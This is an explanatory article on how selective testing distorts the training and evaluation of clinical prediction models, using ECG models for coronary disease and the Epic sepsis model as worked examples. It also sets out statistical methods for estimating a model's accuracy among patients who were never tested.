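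Whether that reverses a ranking depends on which abnormal ECG the normal one is compared with. If doctors catheterise patients with a given abnormal ECG regardless of their symptoms, hidden disease stays at 2% in that group. The normal ECG then outranks the abnormal one only if the abnormality adds less than about 15 percentage points of visible disease. A classic heart-attack trace would still rank above a normal ECG, but a vague abnormality might not.

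Mullainathan and Obermeyer's regressions are consistent with this. They estimate how ECG findings changed a tested patient's chance of having a stent or bypass surgery, holding constant the risk predicted from earlier records. ST elevation added 24.7 percentage points. A T-wave abnormality, a less specific finding, made doctors more likely to test but did not raise the chance of treatment after the test. A normal ECG lowered that chance by 2.1 points, which was within the margin of error. So a normal ECG gave little reassurance about these tested patients, though it was not a sign of disease. The full reversal in the simulation requires stronger selection than these figures show, or a subtler ECG pattern than the ones cardiologists write down.

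### Why weighting on the ECG alone fails

The obvious remedy is to weight the tested patients so that they resemble the untested. Schubert and colleagues gave each tested patient a weight of (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the chance that doctors would test that patient. This method is related to the inverse probability weighting used for laboratory alerts, except that the weighted patients represent only the untested patients instead of all patients.

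If *e* is estimated from the ECG, all tested patients with the same ECG get the same weight. In the group with the weakest signal, each of the 351 tested patients counts as 1.85 people, but the share with hidden disease stays at 74%, so the model learns the same misleading association as before. In the simulation, AUROC among the untested was 0.378 both with and without weighting.

The true testing probabilities also depend on the symptom. Patients with the symptom had a 90% chance of being tested, so each tested one gets a weight of one-ninth. Patients with the weakest ECG signal and no symptom had a 5% chance, so each tested one gets a weight of 19. Under these weights, the 259 tested patients with hidden disease count as about 59 people, and the 92 without it count as about 590. The share with hidden disease becomes 9%, the same as among the untested. AUROC rose to 0.638, although the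 symptom was used only during training and the finished model still read only the ECG.

Training on visible disease alone also gave 0.638 without any weights, but it requires records that distinguish visible from hidden disease. Its predicted probabilities were less accurate too, because they left out the hidden cases.

A hospital could record some of what doctors know, such as troponin results and the patient's main complaint. Mullainathan and Obermeyer show how much leaving out one item, the ECG, can matter. Their main model used 16,381 facts from patients' earlier records but no ECG. In their evaluation sample, 255 tested visits led to treatment. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that another 2,797 visits would have done so if doctors had tested those patients. Doctors would have been missing 92% of treatable blockages, which the researchers took as a sign that the model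 overestimated risk in the untested. When they added the ECG, predicted risk fell for 97.6% of patients. The new model had also learned from what later happened to untested patients, which may explain part of the fall. The rest is consistent with doctors having seen reassuring ECGs and sensibly decided not to test those patients.

### What happened with real ECGs

Schubert and colleagues used emergency records from an urban academic hospital, published as the Nightingale dataset. They had 4,818 ECGs from 2,437 encounters where the patient was catheterised within ten days, and 102,925 ECGs from 65,854 encounters with neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They took three foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on large collections of ECGs, and trained them further on the catheterised patients to predict revascularisation (a stent or bypass surgery) within ten days.

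Untested patients have no such outcome, so for them the researchers used major adverse cardiac events within 30 days. These events, a standard group of outcomes that includes heart attack and death, can result from an untreated blockage.

| Model | Revascularisation, catheterised patients | 30-day events, untested patients | 30-day deaths, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
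| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

An AUROC of 0.381 among untested patients means that the model scores a patient who goes on to have an event lower than one who does not 62% of the time. A developer who evaluated ECGFlow only on catheterised patients would have reported an AUROC of 0.740.

Schubert and colleagues also trained models on data from a hospital in Chongqing, China, to see whether the choice of disease matters. All 18,909 patients in the data had angiography, and the records distinguish the types of coronary disease. They then applied these models to the Nightingale patients.

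| Disease used for training | Same disease, Chongqing | Revascularisation, catheterised | 30-day events, catheterised | 30-day events, untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion heart attack | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| ST-elevation heart attack | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Non-ST-elevation heart attack | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
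| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

A hospital that judged the models by how well they predicted revascularisation among catheterised patients would pick the one for any acute coronary syndrome. Among untested patients, that model is nearly useless, and the occlusion model is the best of the five. When the researchers sorted untested patients into ten equal groups by occlusion score, the event rate rose from 2.7% in the lowest group to 30.5% in the highest. When they sorted them by unstable-angina score, the rate fell from 34.3% to 5.7%. With the model for any acute coronary syndrome, the rate was high in both the lowest and highest groups, as would be expected if the model had learned both real signs of a heart attack and the misleading association.

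Occlusion leaves strong traces on the ECG. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* reports an AUROC of at least 0.95 for detecting it, using 540,372 emergency ECGs paired with catheterisation results. Schubert and colleagues recommend training ECG-only models on a target like occlusion, and adding symptoms and blood tests to find unstable angina as well.

### The two groups were scored on different outcomes

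The fall from 0.740 to 0.381 reflects a change in both the patients and the outcome, and a stent is not equivalent to a death within 30 days. Patients dying of cancer or a severe infection rarely get stents, so a model that has learned who gets stents could rank these patients low for reasons unrelated to hidden coronary disease. The below-chance results for death alone fit this explanation and the researchers' own equally well.

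For the Chongqing models, the effect of changing the outcome can be separated from the effect of changing the patients, because Schubert and colleagues also measured 30-day events among catheterised patients. The broad model's AUROC fell from 0.687 to 0.573 when only the outcome changed, and to 0.517 when the patients changed too, so two-thirds of the fall came from the outcome. For unstable angina, the AUROC fell from 0.486 to 0.402 and then to 0.310. The outcome accounts for about half of that fall, and the model was already ranking catheterised patients the wrong way round before either change. The drop from changing the patients doesn't measure selection alone because, as Schubert and colleagues point out, catheterised patients had treatment that may have prevented some events. They report no such comparison for the three models trained on Nightingale patients, which show the reversal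 most directly.

The unstable-angina result has another possible cause. Heart attacks made up 15% of the Chongqing training ECGs. If the researchers counted every ECG without unstable angina as a negative example, nearly a quarter of the negatives were heart attacks. An unstable-angina model could then do well by giving low scores to ECGs that look like a heart attack, and it would rank heart-attack risk backwards even if doctors had tested everyone. The theory is also complicated by the non-ST-elevation model, which scored 0.680 among untested patients even though non-ST-elevation heart attacks often leave little trace on the ECG.

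Thirty-day events are also a poor count of missed coronary disease. Mullainathan and Obermeyer list cases they miss, including damage that appears after a month and heart attacks treated at another hospital (a large unaffiliated one stood two blocks from theirs). The count also includes events with other causes, since kidney failure, for example, can raise troponin. Clinical guidelines treat a 30-day event rate above 2% as a sign that doctors should have tested a group of patients. In Schubert and colleagues' untested group, the rate was 12.7%. Doctors are unlikely to have overlooked that much coronary disease, so many of these patients were probably very ill with something else or had a known heart problem that doctors chose not to treat invasively.

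Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded patients aged 80 or over, those with a poor prognosis, and untested patients whose doctors had already diagnosed a heart problem. Among the remaining untested patients, the event rate was 0.8% in the lowest of five bands of predicted risk and 5.9% in the highest, so their model ranked these patients in broadly the right order. It was a different kind of model, because it used far more information than an ECG provides and learned partly from events in untested patients, but it shows that selective labels need not reverse a ranking.

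The Nightingale results are good evidence that an AUROC measured on catheterised patients is a poor predictor of how well a model will rank untested patients, but weaker evidence that hidden disease is the main reason.

### Counting untested patients as healthy

Some developers train on all arriving patients instead of only those who were catheterised. The American College of Cardiology's *AI Model Shows High Accuracy in Heart Attack Detection* (2025) describes an ECG model trained on almost 145,000 emergency visits at one American centre. Its AUROC for revascularisation was 0.91 there and 0.81 at a centre in Germany, where its AUROC for heart attacks caused by a ruptured plaque in an artery was 0.85.

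This sample is much closer to the deployment population, but the outcome still depends on doctors. Nobody gets a stent without catheterisation, so a patient whom doctors wrongly sent home counts as not having needed one. If nobody discovers the mistake, a model that flagged the patient is marked wrong. Some mistakes are discovered, and in the German records the researchers found a series of heart attacks that doctors had missed at first and that the model would have flagged several hours earlier.

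The damage is greater if doctors miss disease more often in some groups than in others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer cite a 1999 experiment by Schulman and colleagues, in which doctors read case descriptions with randomly assigned pictures of patients. The doctors were less likely to refer women and people from minorities for heart testing. Suppose that 10% of men and 10% of women in an emergency department have a blocked artery, and that doctors find 80% of the men's blockages and 50% of the women's. The hospital's records will then include a blockage for 8% of the men and 5% of the women. A model trained on those records will underestimate the risk for both sexes, and more so for women, but a hospital that checks it against the same records will find it well calibrated for both.

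Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, worked out when such errors make a model less accurate for one group than another. They call a group undertested if doctors test its members less often than members of another group who are at the same risk. If the two groups have the same mix of features and the same risk for given features, a model cannot distinguish them and is equally accurate for both, however unequal the testing, though that accuracy may be poor.

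In their simulations, accuracy differed between the groups when the groups differed in risk. The researchers generated patients whose true disease status they knew, recorded untested patients as healthy, and made doctors progressively stricter about testing one group. The gap in AUROC between the groups widened with stricter testing if that was the higher-risk group, but never exceeded 0.01 if it was the lower-risk group, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. The higher-risk group contains most of the cases, so missing them puts far more wrong labels in the training data. A missed diagnosis is just as harmful to a patient in either group.

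Gaps also appeared when the disease presented differently in the two groups, as heart attacks can in women and men, and doctors were stricter about testing one group than the other. They widened as either difference grew.

Real hospitals test Black and White patients at different rates, though the differences shrink when researchers compare similar patients. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, studied emergency visits in Boston and Ann Arbor. In Boston, doctors ordered a full blood count at 69.6% of White patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients' visits. After the researchers matched visits on age, sex, main complaint and urgency, the gap fell to 1.7 percentage points.

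White patients also received blood cultures, which help to define sepsis, more often than Black patients did (10.3% versus 9.5% of matched visits). If the number of infections detected were proportional to the number of cultures, the records would understate Black patients' infection rate by about 8% relative to White patients'. The true effect is probably smaller, because the extra cultures presumably went to patients who were less likely to be infected.

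Doctors ordered troponin tests more often for Black patients than for White patients, the reverse of the pattern for infection tests. In Boston, they ordered them at 19.3% of Black patients' matched visits and 17.2% of White patients', and the gap in Ann Arbor was similar. A model that counts untested patients as healthy could therefore underestimate Black patients' risk of infection and overestimate their risk of heart damage relative to White patients', even if it learned both from the same hospital's records.

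## Estimating accuracy among untested patients without testing them

A hospital that adopts a decision rule from elsewhere needs to know how many cases the rule will miss among its own patients. Any missed cases are among the patients the rule does not flag, and doctors follow up few of those. In a hypothetical example, a hospital tries such a rule on 1,100 patients. The rule flags 100, all of whom get the definitive test, and 40 turn out to have the disease. Doctors follow up 200 of the 1,000 unflagged patients and find 4 more cases, but nobody knows how many of the other 800 have the disease.

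### The range that the counts allow

If *u* of those 800 patients have the disease, the rule's sensitivity is 40/(44 + *u*). If none do, it is 40/44, or 91%, the figure a developer would get by counting untested patients as healthy. If all 800 do, it is 40/844, or 5%. Statisticians call these two figures worst-case bounds. The data are consistent with any value in between, and a trial ten times as large with the same proportions would give the same range.

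Other measures suffer less. PPV is exactly 40%, and specificity must lie between 77% and 94%.

It is implausible that all 800 are ill, but to narrow the range, the evaluator has to assume something about the patients whom doctors did not follow up.

### Extrapolating from similar patients

The usual assumption, as in Begg and Greenes's correction, is that untested patients have the same risk as tested patients with the same recorded features. If the 800 have the same 2% risk as the 200, they include 16 cases, and sensitivity is 67%. The evaluator can refine this estimate by calculating risk separately for each age group. Suppose doctors followed up 100 younger patients and found 1 ill, and followed up 100 older patients and found 3 ill. If 700 of the untested patients are younger and 100 are older, applying the same rates gives 7 + 3 = 10 hidden cases, and the sensitivity estimate rises to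 74%.

Lenders similarly estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) use extrapolation to compare how credit models treat different groups. They warn that judging a model only on approved applicants can be highly misleading, especially about fairness.

Extrapolating from tested to untested patients fails when doctors choose whom to test partly on unrecorded signs of disease, as they do for catheterisation. It is also unreliable for any kind of patient whom doctors never test.

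### Carrying the estimate to another hospital

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend extrapolation to a hospital that has no outcomes at all. The source hospital, where the model was trained, has features for all its patients but outcomes only for those whom doctors tested. The target hospital has only its patients' features. The aim is to estimate the model's average error there before anyone switches it on, and this requires four assumptions:

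- At the source hospital, patients with the same features have the same risk whether or not doctors tested them.
- Patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals.
- Doctors at the source hospital test at least some patients of every kind.
- No kind of patient is enormously more common at the target hospital than at the source.

The data cannot confirm either of the first two. If all four hold, the calculation is a matter of weighting, as in this invented example:

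| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the source hospital | 800 | 200 |
| Of these, tested | 400 | 20 |
| Model's average error among the tested | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Patients at the target hospital | 400 | 600 |

The average error among tested patients is 0.11. Weighting them to represent everyone at the source hospital raises the estimate to 0.14. Adjusting for the difference in age between the hospitals, but not for who had the test, gives 0.15. The target hospital's actual average error is 0.22, and estimating it correctly requires both adjustments. With both, each tested younger patient counts as one target patient (400/400), and each tested older patient counts as 30 (600/20).

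With weights of 30, a few unusual patients can distort the result. Ulichney and Coston therefore fit a second model, which predicts the first model's error from a patient's features. They average its predictions over the target hospital's patients, then add a correction from the tested patients:

estimated error = average predicted error at the target + weighted average of (actual error − predicted error) among the tested

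Suppose the second model wrongly predicts an error of 0.20 for older patients. The first term is then 0.16. The actual error among the 20 tested older patients averages 0.10 higher than predicted, and each of them counts 30 times, so the correction adds (20 × 30 × 0.10)/1,000, or 0.06, and returns the estimate to 0.22. If instead the predictions are right and the weights are wrong, the differences between actual and predicted errors average zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust. It protects against a badly fitted model, but not against a false assumption about why doctors tested some patients.

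Ulichney and Coston tried the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. Their source was a large non-teaching hospital in the South. The three targets were a southern teaching hospital with younger patients and more African Americans, a north-eastern teaching hospital with more white patients, and a midwestern hospital with older patients.

The researchers used real patient features but simulated the outcomes and the testing, so that they knew the true error. Older patients had a higher risk. The researchers made testing depend increasingly on age while keeping the share of source patients with a recorded outcome at about 30%. Their estimator had the least bias at all three target hospitals. Correcting only for the difference between hospitals overestimated the error, and the overestimate grew as testing became more selective. Correcting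 only for who had the test was roughly unbiased only when the source and target were the same hospital.

The full method's advantage was less clear when the comparison included random variation as well as bias. At each of the two teaching hospitals, one of the simpler corrections did about as well as the full method, but it was a different one at each hospital. At the midwestern hospital, the results were too uncertain to show which method was best. A hospital could not know beforehand which simpler correction would work, and this is a fair argument for using the full method.

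The researchers then used real test results, including BNP (a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain) and low blood oxygen. For BNP, the error measured among tested source patients was well below the new method's estimate at both teaching hospitals. Nobody can check which figure is right. The comparison is also hard to interpret because mean absolute error depends on patients' risk. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an average error of 0.18 for patients at 10% risk and 0.42 for patients at 30% risk, so a higher figure may mean only that the target hospital's patients are harder to predict.

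A more serious problem is that the features were mostly demographics, body size and type of intensive care unit. Doctors order BNP because they suspect heart failure, often from breathlessness or swollen legs, so the first assumption is probably false here. In Ulichney and Coston's simulations, every method became more biased as a hidden factor's influence on both testing and outcomes increased. Their method was among the best when that influence was mild or moderate, but all the methods failed when it was strong.

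### Using doctors who test more than their colleagues

Some doctors test patients whom their colleagues would send home. Their records therefore contain results for borderline patients, including some whom other doctors would have left untested for unrecorded reasons. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences between doctors in a method they call contraction.

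In the bail example, the method starts from the most lenient judge. If this judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, the outcomes of those 90 are known. To test how a computer program would do if it released only 70, the evaluator has it pick the 20 riskiest of the 90 and treats them as jailed. The evaluator then counts missed court dates among the remaining 70 and compares the total with that of a stricter judge who released 70 of 100. No outcome has to be guessed, because the program only removes people from the released group.

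In a hospital, the decision that reveals the outcome is ordering the test, so the counterpart of the lenient judge is the doctor who tests most:

1. Find doctors with comparable patients. Doctor A sees 1,000, tests 300 and finds 45 cases. Doctor B sees 1,000, tests 200 and finds 34.
2. Have the model score the 300 patients whom A tested, and remove the 100 with the lowest scores.
3. Count the cases among the 200 who remain. Suppose there are 41.
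4. Compare this with B, who found 34 cases with the same number of tests.

If the two caseloads contain the same number of cases, A's choices trimmed by the model have about 1.2 times B's sensitivity (41/34). The sensitivities themselves depend on that number, which is unknown. They are 82% and 68% if it is 50, but about 21% and 17% if it is 200.

Contraction also gives no information about the 700 patients whom A did not test. If the model flagged some of them, nobody could tell whether it was right. This matters less for bail, where a lenient judge may leave only a small group unobserved. In the emergency department that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, doctors catheterised patients at about 1.2% of visits. Even a doctor who did so at twice that rate would leave more than 97% of visits without a result.

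The comparison also depends on the doctors having similar patients. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that which doctor sees a patient is likely to depend on location, insurance and work schedules. If A works nights and sicker patients arrive at night, the 41 cases partly reflect A's shifts. Comparing doctors who work the same shifts in one emergency department would be more convincing.

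A trial can create comparable groups by randomly assigning patients to doctors with or without a model's advice. D'Amour discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for such trials. The method assumes that the outcome depends on the decision and not on whether a person or a computer made it. This is easy to accept for a diagnostic test. Both groups should contain about the same number of cases, so if doctors with the advice find ten more, they also miss about ten fewer, even if the total is unknown.

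It is tempting to go further and use the differences between doctors to calculate the total. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assigned decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects who gets a decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. With two doctors, their formula for the disease rate among patients with the same recorded features becomes:

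disease rate = (difference in cases found) ÷ (difference in tests ordered) = (45 − 34)/(300 − 200) = 11%

This implies 110 cases per 1,000 patients, of which A missed 65. But 11% is the rate among the extra patients whom A tested, and it applies to everyone only if those patients were of average risk. If doctors test the most worrying patients first, the people neither doctor tested are healthier than those extra patients, and 110 is too high.

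Chen, Li and Mao call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong and derive bounds that apply when those conditions don't hold. In this example, the bounds based on A's records are 45 and 745 cases per 1,000 patients. The bounds based on B's records are 34 and 834, so they don't narrow A's range.

Doctors can differ in skill as well as in how readily they test. Judges can differ in similar ways, but studies of courts often assume that a defendant's chance of release tends to rise with a judge's overall leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows that this assumption fails when judges receive equally informative signs about risky and safe defendants and hold no strong presumption about either. In the hospital, suppose a less skilled Doctor C tests 300 patients and finds only 30 cases. Comparing C with B gives a disease rate of −4%, which is impossible. If C had found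 39 cases, the formula would give a plausible 5%, and the evaluator would have no warning that the estimate was unreliable.

### Treating agreement among experts as an answer

Comparing doctors cannot help with patients whom no doctor tests. In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using experts' agreement as the outcome for such patients. If experienced doctors never test a certain kind of patient for a disease, it may be because those patients don't have it.

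Their method trains one model to predict the experts' decisions. Where that model predicts less than a 5% chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome, the method records the experts' implied judgement as the outcome. Inverse probability weighting then corrects for selection among the remaining cases. Suppose that 600 of the 800 untested patients in the imaginary hospital are of kinds that doctors almost never follow up. Counting those 600 as healthy leaves at most 200 hidden cases, so the lower bound on sensitivity rises from 5% to 16%.

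De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the idea on 83,311 reports to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome, available only for investigated reports, is whether the authorities remove the child from home within two years. Adding the workers' judgements made little difference to overall accuracy, probably because the workers had confidently rejected few reports.

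In a second version, the researchers altered the data to include many confident rejections, all of them correct. A model trained only on investigated reports then did badly on the rejected ones. This weakness appeared only when the evaluation included the rejected reports, which shows how much an evaluation can miss by leaving them out. The result cannot show that real experts are right, because the researchers made the rejections correct when they altered the data.

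The 2021 paper extends the method to records in which only one expert assessed each case. The extended method checks whether a confident prediction of the experts' decision rests on the decisions of many experts or a few. But many experts can share a mistake. If doctors widely believe that young women rarely have heart attacks, they will seldom test young women for one, and the method will record these patients as healthy. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the records alone cannot show whether experts who agree are right. They suggest checking whether the method treats demographic groups differently, but do not consider this check conclusive.

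The problem is worse when the model is meant to improve on the experts' judgement. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers forecasts of neurological recovery, where the doctors' prognosis can determine whether anyone observes the outcome. Weighting or filling in the missing outcomes then requires assumptions that are hard to justify, particularly if doctors also relied on bedside signs they didn't record.

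### How much sicker could the untested patients be?

An evaluator who doesn't trust any of these assumptions fully can still ask how wrong they would have to be to matter. This is called sensitivity analysis, which has nothing to do with a test's sensitivity. For the imaginary hospital, it means varying the risk among the 800 untested patients:

| Risk compared with followed-up patients | Hidden cases | Sensitivity |
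|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 91% |
| Half | 8 | 77% |
| The same | 16 | 67% |
| Twice | 32 | 53% |
| Five times | 80 | 32% |
| Fifty times (everyone is ill) | 800 | 5% |

If the untested patients have at most twice the risk of those followed up, sensitivity is between 53% and 91%. A hospital that would accept a sensitivity of 50% can tolerate 36 hidden cases among the untested patients. That is a risk of 4.5%, or 2.25 times the rate among followed-up patients. Doctors and statisticians can then debate whether the untested patients' risk could plausibly be that high.

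These figures don't account for uncertainty in the 2% rate, which comes from only four cases and has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5%. If the true rate is 5%, doubling it allows for up to 80 hidden cases, and the lower bound drops to 32%.

The best way to defend a limit is to start with why doctors followed up those 200 patients. If they chose people who looked unwell, the untested patients should be at lower risk, and sensitivity is probably at least 67%. If follow-up depended on who could travel to the clinic, the untested patients might be frailer and at higher risk. Reading a sample of case notes may help distinguish these explanations.

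The effects of recorded features give a rough idea of how much an unrecorded one might matter. In the earlier example, adjusting for age reduced the predicted number of hidden cases from 16 to 10. An unrecorded factor would have to more than triple those 10 cases to exceed the 32 that the doubling limit allows. That would be a much larger effect than age had, but a single missing item can matter a great deal, as the ECG did in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's predictions.

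Later records can also help. If 10 of the 800 patients return with the disease and doctors conclude that they already had it at the first visit, sensitivity is at most 40/54, or 74%. The lack of a later diagnosis is weaker evidence that a patient didn't have the disease, since patients may recover without treatment or go to another hospital.

If the argument remains unsettled, the hospital can test a random sample of the 800. If it tests 75 and finds no disease, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the group's risk is below about 4%, the same limit that the doubling assumption gives. If the true risk is 2%, however, there is a 78% chance that the 75 will include at least one case. With only one case, the hospital would need to test about 120 patients in all to support the same limit.

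## The first Epic sepsis model: accuracy borrowed from clinicians' suspicion

Clinicians' decisions affect a model's inputs as well as its recorded outcomes. When a doctor orders antibiotics, the order soon appears in the electronic record, and a sepsis model that uses it may raise the patient's score. An analyst who later compares scores with outcomes may conclude that the model predicted sepsis, although the doctor had already suspected it.

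Sepsis prediction is especially prone to this error. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment improves survival, but its first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) notes that no definitive test exists. Doctors therefore act on suspicion. They order a blood culture, measure lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen) and start antibiotics and intravenous fluids, often before the patient meets any formal definition of sepsis.

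### What went into the score

Epic built its first sepsis model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health organisations between 2013 and 2015, according to Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023) in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*. The model is a penalised logistic regression. It gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small, so that chance patterns in the training data have less influence. If *p* is the predicted risk and each *x* is an input:

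log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₖ*x*ₖ

Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the model has 50 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, past hospital visits and medication orders. If an antibiotic order changes its *x* from 0 to 1, it multiplies the predicted odds of sepsis by e^*β*. If that factor were 3, the order would raise a patient's score from 3 to about 8.5 on the model's scale of 0 to 100. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, so the order could set off an alert even though the patient's condition had not changed.

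Clinicians' judgement also shaped what the model learned to predict. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis in its training data. Karandeep Singh, one of the model's evaluators, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and cases they missed altogether did not count as sepsis.

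*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, by Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this problem from ordinary data leakage, in which a model uses information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge diagnosis. An antibiotic order is already in the record when the software computes the score, so checking the timestamps does not reveal the problem. But patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis have no such order, and an early warning is most useful for them.

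Records of clinicians' activity can be very informative. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no vital signs, laboratory results or notes. These models were nearly as accurate as published models that used the full record.

### Accuracy before and after doctors acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how well Epic's model predicted sepsis before clinicians showed signs of suspecting it. They used 77,582 adult hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre between October 2018 and December 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of these (4.9%). The model computed a score every 20 minutes, and the hospital's alert threshold was 6.

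Patients counted as septic if they met either of two official American definitions, one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and one from Medicare. Nobody records when a doctor first suspects sepsis, so the researchers inferred it from the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 84.8% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. A lactate test was the first order in nearly half the cases.

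The researchers gave each hospitalisation a single score, the highest that the model produced before a chosen cut-off. This imitates an alert that fires the first time the score crosses a threshold. For example, a patient's score might stay at 4 or below until 10:00, when a doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics and the score rises to 9. At 10:45 the patient's blood pressure drops, which completes the sepsis criteria, and that night, in intensive care, the score reaches 30. The patient's highest score is 30 over the whole stay, 9 before meeting the sepsis criteria and 4 before the first order. With a threshold of 6, the model catches the patient if the cut-off is the end of the stay or the moment the criteria are met, but misses the patient if the cut-off is the first order.

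| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores before the first sign of testing or treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The AUROC of 0.87 is a poor measure of early warning because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis and were being treated for it. Removing those scores caused the larger fall, from 0.87 to 0.62. Removing scores between the first order and the sepsis criteria lowered the AUROC further, to 0.47, and only this second fall relates to clinicians' suspicion. With both sets of scores removed, the PPV was 5%, about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so an alert gave doctors almost no new information about who would become septic.

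### Why the highest score needs a matching window

An AUROC of 0.47 can be judged against 0.5, the value expected from a coin toss, only if both groups of patients have the same opportunity to reach a high score. A patient who is scored more often has more chances of an unusually high score.

In the Michigan study, the window for counting scores was probably much shorter for patients with sepsis than for patients without it. The published PPVs and sensitivities are consistent with about 15,600 false alarms in each of the three evaluations, which suggests that Kamran and colleagues shortened the window for patients with sepsis but kept the whole stay for everyone else. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, enough time for about 15 scores, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, enough for about 258.

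In the extreme case where every score were an independent random number, a patient with *n* scores would have a higher maximum than a patient with *m* scores with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). Comparing 15 scores from a patient with sepsis with 258 from a patient without it would then give an AUROC of about 0.05. Over full stays the bias reverses. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours, which gives 804 scores, and comparing those with 258 would give an AUROC of 0.76. Real scores change slowly, so the number of scores must have a far smaller effect, but it would tend to raise the 0.87 and lower the other two figures.

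The scores before the first order may therefore be more informative than 0.47 suggests. The model flagged 20% of the patients who developed sepsis in the period before that order, which was often only a few hours. It flagged about 21% of the others, but over stays that typically lasted three and a half days. Some of that difference in pace could reflect the time of day or the stage of the stay, since Bennett and colleagues found that scores tended to peak early in a hospitalisation. The alerts would still have been a heavy burden, with about 20 flagged patients for each one the model identified before clinicians acted.

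An evaluator can avoid unequal windows by judging each prediction separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated Epic's second model this way, checking every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. The highest-score method made the model look more accurate partly because patients without sepsis stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, leaving little time for a false alarm.

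### How much came from doctors' orders?

Jenna Wiens, the Michigan study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*). But an earlier cut-off also removes other information, so a model might do worse simply because it has less data. Patients' records contained a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders by the time they met the sepsis criteria, compared with 22 at the first sign of treatment.

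Kamran and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they sorted the patients with sepsis into five groups by the number of orders in the record when treatment began. In every group, Epic's model did worse on predictions made before the first sign of treatment than on predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The gap narrowed as the number of orders increased, which suggests that a lack of data was part of the problem.

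They also built a simple baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders.

| Model | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before first sign of treatment | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Baseline without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The baseline model's AUROC fell by 0.09 even though the model could not use doctors' orders. If the AUROC of Epic's model fell by the same amount for the same reasons, about three-fifths of its total fall was unrelated to those orders. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much Epic's model depended on the orders.

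That estimate could be too low, because nurses' assessments may also reflect suspicion of sepsis, and the baseline model lost some of those too. It could also be too high, because Epic's model used laboratory results, which the baseline did not, and part of the extra fall may come from losing real measurements of the patient's condition. Yang and colleagues warn against treating any such difference as the exact contribution of clinical judgement, because moving the cut-off changes which patients and predictions the evaluator compares.

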